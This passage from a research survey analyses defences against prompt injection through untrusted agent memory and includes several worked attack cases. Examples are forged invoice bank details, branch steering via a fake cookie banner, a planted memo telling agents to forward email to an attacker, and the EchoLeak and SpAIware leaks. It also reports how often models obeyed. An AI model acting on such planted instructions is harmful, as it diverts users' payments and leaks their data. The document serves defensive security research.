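Even if every label in the harness is correct and the user never approves a false value, untrusted memory can still influence the agent. An isolated planner doesn't read the attacker's text, so it can't follow instructions in it. But the agent still uses information from that text, and the planner may see some of the effects, such as a yes or no from the quarantined model, an empty search or an error. Depending on the channel, an attacker can change which tools the agent calls, the values it passes to them, or only the answer the user reads.

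### Wrong values in a correct plan

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that reads a calendar and then emails someone called John. The planner has already chosen these steps, so text planted in the calendar can't add another one, but it can change what the email says. The forged Northfield account gets through in the same way, because untrusted memory can still change the values passed to tools, though not which tools the planner chooses.

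Checking the labels on those values closes that gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes agents in a formal programming language, includes an email tool that sends a message only if its subject and body are both labeled trusted. Noninterference then guarantees that changing the untrusted data cannot affect a subject or body that passes the check. CaMeL, TMA-NM and PerMIT can make similar checks before a payment.

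Such a check covers only the arguments that somebody decided to protect. In ClawMMU, a reviewed list marks each tool argument as either checked or safe to take from any source, and the harness refuses calls with unlisted arguments. Hu and colleagues consider arguments wrongly marked safe the main remaining risk. A reviewer might mark the body of an email safe, for example, but an email telling the firm's accountant that Northfield has changed banks could cost as much as a forged payment.

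### Branches the attacker can choose

A plan can contain conditions. For example, the planner might tell the agent to pay an invoice today if it is overdue and otherwise schedule it for the end of the month. The quarantined model has to read the invoice to check whether it is overdue, so an attacker who writes a false due date chooses which action the agent takes.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Isolation provides the first, so only the planner decides which calls a plan contains and under what conditions they run. It doesn't provide the second, so untrusted data can still manipulate the calls' arguments or the values that determine whether those conditions are met.

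One version of CaMeL is adapted to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Its planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch in advance for almost everything that might appear there. Its plans had 39.7 branches on average, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already said to deal with any cookie notice, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site, taking only steps the planner had written. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped this attack on one kind of banner but not on another. Having a second model check the result didn't reliably stop it without disrupting ordinary tasks. Another attack, which altered the advertisement's pixels, got past both checks.

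These tests left out CaMeL's policies, because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. A call to a payment tool does have a fixed meaning, so policies can better protect an ordinary agent that uses such tools. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents, untrusted data can also affect which existing branch of a plan runs, but can't add new branches. The paper doesn't count this as a violation of control-flow integrity. That seems reasonable if the user would accept every branch, but users shouldn't want an attacker to be able to trigger a branch that updates the supplier register whenever an email announces new bank details.

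This channel changes which planned tool calls run. A plan with no conditions on untrusted data closes it. Labels can also close it if they track conditions as well as values, which ordinary data labels don't. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a plan that sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0, depending on an answer from a quarantined model that has read both the attacker's email and the user's private notes. The planner wrote both numbers, so both pass the label check, but the choice between them can reveal something about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values by the conditions that controlled them. In the invoice example, this would let a policy block an early payment triggered by an untrusted due date, but it would also block the payment when the due date is genuine.

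### How much can a narrow output carry?

Some planners do read answers from the quarantined model, as long as each answer comes from a short list. An answer from a list of n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information. For eight categories and 20 answers,

log₂ 8 = 3 bits per answer

20 × 3 = 60 bits in total

This allows 8²⁰ (about 1.15 × 10¹⁸) sequences of answers. With the same trusted inputs and the same random choices, the attacker can make the planner produce at most that many different plans. If the planner has already written a program with only four possible paths, the attacker can choose only among those four, no matter how many bits are available.

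The planner reads the 60 bits as 20 labels that the developer wrote, such as "invoice" or "refund". It doesn't turn them into letters, though 60 bits would be enough for seven letters in ordinary computer text. An attacker can make the quarantined model answer "refund" when nobody has asked for one, and the planner will then do whatever it does about refunds. The attacker can't tell the planner to email the customer list to a particular address, because none of the labels contains that instruction or the address.

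Untrusted content can cause a serious loss even when it can influence only a single bit. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, by Dongol (2026), describes a support desk whose agent uses a quarantined model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential. If the model returns yes, the agent sends the order details. An attacker who doesn't know the credential can write an email that gets the model to return yes anyway. The solution is to have the model extract the credential and let ordinary code compare it with the real one.

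Dongol tested the same weakness on recorded runs of Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard an account with a secret code. One 18-character input got past 43 players' defences, which used 36 different codes. These were selected examples, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

How much untrusted memory can influence also depends on the type of output. Costa and colleagues rank output types by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no up to free text, which has no limit. A policy can then allow an action that depends on an untrusted yes or no but refuse one that depends on untrusted free text. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the planner read whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with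 Security Guarantees* (2026) has almost the same list, plus dates.

A single decimal number could carry more information than all 20 of the categories above, because computers commonly store decimals in 64 bits. A planner might even decode a message from a long list of numbers, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 is much safer because it carries only about 3.5 bits.

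They tested three agents. The shopping agent read two scores for each product review. The calendar agent read time slots, and the bug-fixing agent read a bug category, file numbers and line numbers:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | With narrow outputs | Tasks completed, undefended | With narrow outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
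| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Narrow outputs did not hurt the first two agents' performance. The bug-fixing agent did much worse with them, probably because a written bug report contains a lot of information that categories and line numbers leave out.

The zeros apply to hidden instructions. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception. In the shopping test, the attacker wanted to stop the agent from buying a certain product, and enough scathing fake reviews might do that even if each review is scored accurately. The agent uses the median score, so a single fake review has little effect.

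In the bug-fixing agent, a planner that never sees the bug report writes three plans for a fix. A quarantined judge reads the report and returns only the number of the best plan. A malicious report can therefore influence which plan the judge picks, but it can't add a new one.

The calendar agent has a weakness that only appears with memory. It copies the outsider's description of the meeting into the user's calendar by handle, without reading it. But the planner can read the calendar, so it could read that description when it schedules the next meeting. To prevent this, the harness has to keep the description labeled as untrusted in the calendar and hidden from the planner.

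### Which entries the search returns

An attacker may be able to influence a plan without planting a false statement, by keeping a true one out of the search results. The RAG memory in the Trojan Hippo tests returned the eight closest matches. If trusted and untrusted entries competed for those eight places, an attacker who planted eight passages that closely match "Northfield bank account" could crowd out the note in which the user typed the real number. An isolated planner would then get eight handles and no text it could read. It might use one of the handles, ask the user or try another tool, so crowding can change both the values the planner uses and the tools it chooses.

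Storing trusted and untrusted memory separately helps here, although it made little difference by itself when the planner read both stores. If the harness searches the trusted store separately, with its own eight places, the number of untrusted entries no longer matters. PerMIT has a separate search like this.

Trusted and untrusted memory each need their own index, word statistics and storage space. Many search methods give extra weight to words that are rare across the whole collection. If the harness calculates rarity over both stores, an attacker can change the ranking of trusted entries by repeating a word in untrusted ones. If the stores also share space, and the memory system deletes its oldest entries when that space runs out, a flood of junk email could make it delete the user's notes.

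None of this prevents untrusted entries from crowding each other out of the search results. If Northfield emails a genuine warning about fraud, 20 forged invoices could keep it out of the results. The labels can't help because the warning and the invoices are both labeled untrusted. The agent could return more results or sort them by sender, but an attacker can send more emails or use more addresses.

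### Errors and missing results

Untrusted memory can still change which tools the planner chooses by causing errors. Suppose an attacker sends an invoice with no readable amount. The quarantined model can't extract one, so the harness reports an error. The planner then writes a reasonable new plan to email the supplier for another copy. The attacker has caused a tool call without giving an instruction. If the error message quotes the invoice, the planner also sees the attacker's text.

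PerMIT closes the channel by giving the planner the same kind of reply whether or not a search of untrusted memory finds anything. But the planner may then build a payment around an empty handle, which the tool or the user has to catch. A plan made in advance can instead include a branch for failure, such as one that tells the user the amount is missing. The attacker can still trigger that branch but can't make the planner improvise.

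*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels that leak private information from their own system. One uses an indirect dependency, in which a private value affects what the agent visibly does even though no message contains the value. The other uses an error that the attacker triggers. If the error occurs only for some private values, an observer can learn something about the value from whether the program continues. The developers also discuss a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates.

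Refusals can leak information in the same way. In one of Dongol's examples, an attacker gets an agent to call an internal tool that a private user setting either permits or forbids. Outsiders can't see the call, but if the attacker can see an error message reporting the refusal, they learn the setting. So a harness that correctly blocks a call should also limit who can see that it was blocked.

### Answers that mislead the user

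If an agent displays the forged account number from untrusted memory, the number affects only the agent's answer. But if the user then types that number into a payment request, the attacker controls where the payment goes, even though the labels are correct and nobody has approved anything by mistake.

None of the designs fully closes this channel. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL's developers say they don't try to prevent misleading text. Louck's TMA-NM also allows misleading text, but it can show an answer's source. An agent could refuse to use untrusted memory in its answers, but then it couldn't summarise an email.

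A harness could at least record the untrusted values it has displayed. If the user later types one of them into a payment request, the harness could show a warning that the value came from an unverified email. This wouldn't help with advice. If a planted memory makes the agent recommend a particular company, there may be no exact value to match when the user decides to buy from it.

### Protecting the arguments or the decision

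A gate can check where a tool's arguments came from or what influenced the decision to call the tool. ClawMMU mostly does the former. Hu and colleagues argue that anything in the model's context may influence its decision, and that a label can't capture how the model reasoned.

Suppose the planner in ClawMMU reads in a planted note that last month's payment to Northfield bounced. It decides to pay again, using the account number and amount the user typed. Every argument is trusted, so the gate allows the payment, and the firm pays twice. The attacker may gain nothing if the money goes to the real Northfield, but the firm still has to recover the second payment.

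Fides as tested had the opposite weakness, because its policies protected the decision but not the arguments. The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Decision to call the tool | Values passed to it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Planner writes the calls in advance, but untrusted data can choose a branch | Policies check their source |
| Fides, as tested | Policies block protected calls after the planner reads untrusted text | Policies allow untrusted values |
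| ClawMMU | Open to influence, except under standing permissions | Harness checks their source |
| TMA-NM | Open to influence if the values are trusted | Harness checks their source before important actions |
| PerMIT | Planner reads only trusted or approved text | User must have typed or approved them |

A limit on the number of payments does not fully solve the double payment, because an injected call can use up the limit before the real one. In Dongol's example, the monitor allows only one message. The injected call sends the attacker a private code, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted.

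### What does an injection add?

Some of these channels exist even if the model never follows an injected instruction. Anyone can put a false account number on an invoice, and an agent that trusts invoices will pay that account. Dongol's work on relative security separates this kind of harm from the harm that injected instructions add. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model reads untrusted content as data and never obeys it.

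The original version is about leaks. An agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any private values that the reference wouldn't also let the attacker tell apart. In November 2026, Dongol added relative integrity, which is about actions. Let TE(τ) be the sequence of trusted inputs and effects, such as payments and emails, in a run τ. The property concerns every run τ for which another run has the same trusted inputs but a different sequence. For each of these, there must be a reference run τ̂ from a matching starting state with

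TE(τ̂) = TE(τ)

The reference may read different untrusted content to produce the same sequence. Relative integrity lets untrusted content change the agent's actions, but only in ways that some untrusted content could have changed the reference's. Noninterference is stricter and would not let untrusted content change anything.

Dongol applies this to an agent that the user has told to pay an invoice. Relative integrity still holds if the agent obeys an instruction in the invoice to change the payee to the attacker, because the reference would have made the same payment if the attacker had put their own name in the payee field. Obeying an instruction to make an extra payment violates the property, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice. Obeying an instruction to delete the email afterwards also violates it.

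By this standard, the forged Northfield payment comes from a flaw in the plan rather than from an injection. The plan takes bank details from an invoice, so even a model that resisted every injection would be vulnerable. The firm would have to change the plan, for example by having the agent check the account against the firm's supplier register.

The order of events matters too. Suppose the agent would normally make a payment before the user cancels it, but an injection delays the payment until after the cancellation. The inputs and the payment are the same as in an honest run, but the sequence is different. A reference that makes no payment after a cancellation can't reproduce that sequence.

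An agent can satisfy relative integrity but fail relative security. In EchoLeak, a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email made the assistant include the user's data in the web address of an image. In Dongol's model of the attack, relative integrity holds because the assistant includes images even without the attack, but relative security fails because the address leaks private data. A plain dual-LLM agent gets the same results when the quarantined model can read the user's notes and put them in a reply that the planner was already going to send. Labels that stop private data from leaving prevent this leak, but in Dongol's example they also block the legitimate reply.

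The support desk passes both tests, even though one email can obtain the order details for every valid credential. The reference already confirms whether an email contains the right credential, so the attacker learns nothing new by that measure, and it already sends the same details to a genuine customer, so the action isn't new either. But no single email would make the reference release the details for two different credentials. Dongol therefore adds a stricter property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The support desk fails this test until ordinary code compares the credentials.

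Dongol's proofs, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, cover simplified models of agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. An agent whose model chooses each call as it goes has no fixed plan to compare its behavior with. Passing also doesn't mean the agent is useful, since a monitor that refuses every call passes.

One model, by Dongol, recreates the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT, in which a web page planted an instruction in memory and later chats loaded it. The model's monitor blocks image requests after the agent reads a web page but not after it loads its memory. A new session clears the web page from the context, but loading the memory brings the instruction back. Treating the memory load as another untrusted read fixes the leak, provided the agent eventually stops obeying injections.

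## How far can the reported zero attack rates be trusted?

In reported tests, no attacks succeeded against the label rule, PerMIT, TMA-NM or *MemLineage*. A 0% rate may mean that an attack can't work, or that the researchers tried too few attacks, tried weak ones, or made a mistake in the test. A proof can rule out far more attacks than a test can, but only if the real software meets the proof's assumptions.

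### What no successes in 20 cases can rule out

If an attack works one time in ten, a test with 20 cases will still produce a 0% attack rate about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. Wilson's formula is a common way to calculate one. For x successes in n cases, with p = x/n and z = 1.96,

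upper limit = [p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When there are no successes, p = 0 and the formula simplifies to

upper limit = z² / (n + z²) ≈ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

If no attacks succeed in 20 cases, the upper limit on the true attack rate is about 16%, and if none succeed in 192, it is about 2%. A test would need more than 380 cases without a successful attack to bring the limit below 1%.

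The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the attacks of concern. Each Trojan Hippo result comes from 20 cases, but these pair only five attack emails, one per subject, with four user requests each. If an attack's success depended entirely on the email, there would be only five independent cases, and the upper limit for a reported rate of zero would be 43%.

Repeating a test adds even less evidence. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) ran an experiment 5,040 times, but on only nine models, and nearly every set of 40 repeats gave 40 identical results. Leong considers the number of independent observations closer to nine than to 5,040.

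### What a proof covers

PerMIT's theorems cover every text an attacker could write, not just a tested sample. But if the harness labels an entry wrongly, the theorems guarantee nothing about that run, not even an upper limit on the attack rate such as 2% or 16%.

A test covers far fewer attacks than a proof, but it runs the actual software, including any bugs. Jiang and colleagues found a bug in the label rule's code after attacks succeeded with GLM-5. With Mem0, 5% of attacks also succeeded on two other models, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The rule's proof is sound, so checking it again wouldn't have revealed either problem.

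A simulation, like a proof, can depend on untested assumptions. Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion attempts to get a poisoned entry approved for PerMIT's shared memory, and none of their nine attack strategies exceeded the limit they had calculated. But they chose how often the simulated reviewers would catch poisoned entries, so the results don't show how often real reviewers would catch them.

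### How researchers tested each defence

The table compares the tests behind several reported zero attack rates. It includes Memory Sandbox, a defence in Leong's study that removes the tool an agent uses to read its saved memories.

| Defence | Model | Attack | Rival defences | Attack success with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label rule | Live | Adapted to each defence | Three other simple rules, built for the benchmark | 15–100% |
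| PerMIT | Live | Benchmark emails, with no adaptive search against the verifying models | Two published methods, rebuilt by PerMIT's developers | 0–80% |
| *MemLineage*, main test | Scripted | Fixed | No published system | 100% |
| *MemLineage*, live test | Live | Fixed | No published system | 0–25% |
| TMA-NM | Live | Direct attacks and three kinds of laundering | All built by Louck | 84% direct, 68% laundering |
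| Memory Sandbox | Live | Fixed | Five others, built by Leong | 89% |

The main *MemLineage* test doesn't use a language model. Its harness replays fixed attacks, so 1,000 reruns gave identical results. The test shows that the gate works as designed when the labels are right, but not how often attacks would succeed against a real agent.

The live test of *MemLineage* is more realistic but small. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 5 successful attacks in 20 trials without the defence to none with it. If the defence made no difference, all five successes would fall in the undefended group only about 2% of the time. The defence therefore probably helped, although the true attack success rate with it could still be as high as 16%. GPT-5.4 mini went from 2 of 10 to 0 of 10, which is much weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 never carried out the attacker's action, even undefended, so its result can't show whether the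 defence works.

*MemLineage* had the same problem with six banking cases from AgentDojo, where only one attack succeeded without a defence. It then deliberately modified the agent to trust workflow records in tool results. After that change, all six attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. This is a clearer comparison, but the upper limit on the attack success rate for 0 of 6 is still 39%.

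The results for rival defenses also need some care, because Jiang and colleagues tested versions they had rebuilt themselves. One was A-MemGuard, which compares memories with one another, and the other was a simpler auditor that inspects each memory separately. With RAG memory, A-MemGuard only reduced attack success on Kimi K2.5 from 80% to 70%. The original auditor can delete or rewrite suspicious entries, but the rebuilt version only deletes them. With RAG memory, the rebuilt version still stopped all attacks on six of seven models, and 5% succeeded on GLM-5.

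A filter with no formal guarantee scored almost as well as PerMIT. But the attacker had optimised these emails against undefended memory, and nobody rewrote them to get past the auditor or PerMIT's verifying models. PerMIT's proof covers its isolation but not the verifiers' judgement, and Jiang and colleagues list adaptive attacks on live verifiers as an open question.

The zero attack rates that Das and colleagues report for the label rule are harder to dismiss, because their program could try up to 320 emails against each combination of subject, memory design and defence. However, they defined success so strictly that an email that leaked only half of the user's personal details would count as a failed attack.

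### An instruction can stay in memory without taking effect

Leong's study, first released in May 2026 and revised in October, scores whether the agent stores an injected instruction separately from whether it acts on it. In the first of four sessions, the user asks the agent to find compliance rules in a document store and save them. One document is a fake compliance memo with an instruction to forward all outgoing email to an outside auditor, whose address belongs to the attacker. After two harmless sessions, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update.

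Most of the 29 hosted models that Leong tested saved the attacker's address, and 18 emailed it at least once. Three others saved it in most runs but never emailed it. Leong then changed the last request for those three, and for GPT-5.1 as a comparison, by supplying the content of the update and asking the agent to send it:

| Model | Saved the attacker's address | Emailed the attacker when asked for a draft | Emailed the attacker when asked to send |
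|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

The attack succeeded in 0 of 40 runs on GPT-5.4, which gives an upper limit of 9% on the attack rate, but only for requests for a draft. The model hadn't rejected the injected instruction in those runs; it had nothing to forward because it hadn't sent any email. A modest change to the request raised the rate to 100%.

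Leong designed this follow-up after seeing the zero attack rates. It changed both the content and the request to send, so it can't show which made the difference. It does show that the original zeros weren't evidence of resistance.

If planted instructions never take effect, the overall attack success rate is zero even when every attack reaches memory. A defence can therefore appear to work without keeping any planted instructions out. Those instructions remain in memory and might take effect later, with a different request or a new model.

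Leong tested Memory Sandbox on nine open-weight models chosen for their vulnerability, and all nine saved something in every attack run. Four filters stopped no attacks, but Memory Sandbox reduced attack success to zero on eight of the nine models. When Leong tried it on models hosted by Amazon, three got around it by searching the document store again and finding the original memo. Mistral Large 3 emailed the attacker in 39 of 40 runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. In a separate test on two OpenAI models, using Memory Sandbox and also removing document search stopped the attack in all 905 runs.

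Checking what the agent saved can also expose mistakes in a test. In Leong's first test of hosted models, the document store was empty, so the agents never saw the memo. That test found no successful attacks in 210 runs, which gave an upper limit of under 2% on the attack rate. With the memo in place, three Gemini models that had seemed safe emailed the attacker in 1, 5 and 10 of their 10 runs.

A later version of the test had a bug that saved the name of a memory entry but lost its contents. GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in 0 of 10 runs with the bug and 10 of 10 without it. An overall attack rate of zero could therefore come from this bug or from a resistant model, and inspecting the saved memory can show which.

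The content of the saved entry also matters. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where memory held a plain instruction to forward email. They did not in the other 23 runs, where memory held a warning, a note to verify the address first, or no mention of the address. Counting calls to the save tool would miss this difference.

### Did the effect come from memory?

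An agent's behaviour B in a later session depends on the user's request x, its memory M, the conversation history H and its environment E, such as the inbox and documents it can open:

B = f(x, M, H, E)

If the conversation H still contains the attacker's email, a harmful action doesn't show that memory influenced the agent, because the model may just be rereading the email. Xu and colleagues therefore cleared the conversation in the tool-choice experiment and repeated the tests without poisoned memory. When x, H and E are the same in each run, a consistent difference in the agent's tool calls must come from the memory M.

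Clearing the history doesn't isolate the effect of memory if the attacker's text is still in the environment, like the Trojan Hippo email that stays in the inbox. In Leong's main experiment, the agent searched the document store again during a harmless session in 1,480 of 2,520 attack runs, so it may have seen the memo a second time. Those runs aren't evidence that the instruction survived through memory alone.

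Removing the recall tool is a better test of whether memory matters. This reduced attack success from 99.6% to zero on the seven models whose results Leong could reproduce.

### MemoryDojo follows one injection through many sessions

Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo, released in November 2026, to close these other routes. They add the attacker's text to only one tool result. Every session starts with a fresh context, and the scores for later effects exclude the session in which the text arrived. The text can then reach later sessions only through memory, unless the agent has copied it into a file or message.

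The benchmark has 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks. Of these, 93 stay within one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack) and 31 mix all four. The other 31 also mix domains, but start with about 48 ordinary conversations already in memory. The attacker's goals include getting the agent to send a particular email, transfer $10 or recommend a hotel.

Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti keeps a graph of facts, and Mem0 extracts separate facts. Memora links facts to the sessions they came from. Letta has a core memory that the model always sees, plus searchable archives.

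They used a plain attack and an optimised one. For the optimised attack, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the text for each memory system, using feedback from a separate practice environment. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the single-domain sequences. The storage and retrieval columns are for the optimised attack, and the last two columns show the plain attack first:

| Memory system | Text stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Later sessions in which the attack succeeded | Sequences with at least one success |
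|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

Testing Letta with only the plain attack understates its risk by a factor of three. Optimising the attack made Letta retrieve the injected text only slightly more often, but the agent acted on the retrieved text 64% of the time instead of 24%.

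Results also depended on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini, Graphiti retrieved the injected text in 38% of later sessions, but the attack succeeded in only 0.28% of them. Memora's attack success rate with the same model was 48.7%. The optimiser had tuned the attacks only against Luna, so attacks tailored to the other models might succeed more often.

Timing mattered for some systems. When the text arrived halfway through a sequence, the share of later sessions affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% for Letta but rose from 21.0% to 25.0% for Mem0.

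Yang and colleagues left testing defences to future work. But their results show that the attack rate measured with a defence in place could depend heavily on the memory system, even if the defence itself does nothing.

In an extreme example, Letta had no defence, yet no attacks succeeded in later sessions in any of the 124 runs that began with a full memory, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3%. The injected text was still in memory after 96% of the insertions, but Letta retrieved it in only 8% of later sessions. On the mixed-domain sequences without the earlier conversations, at least one attack succeeded in 37.9% of Letta's runs. A developer who tested only accounts with long histories could conclude that Letta was safe, while new users with almost empty memories remained exposed.
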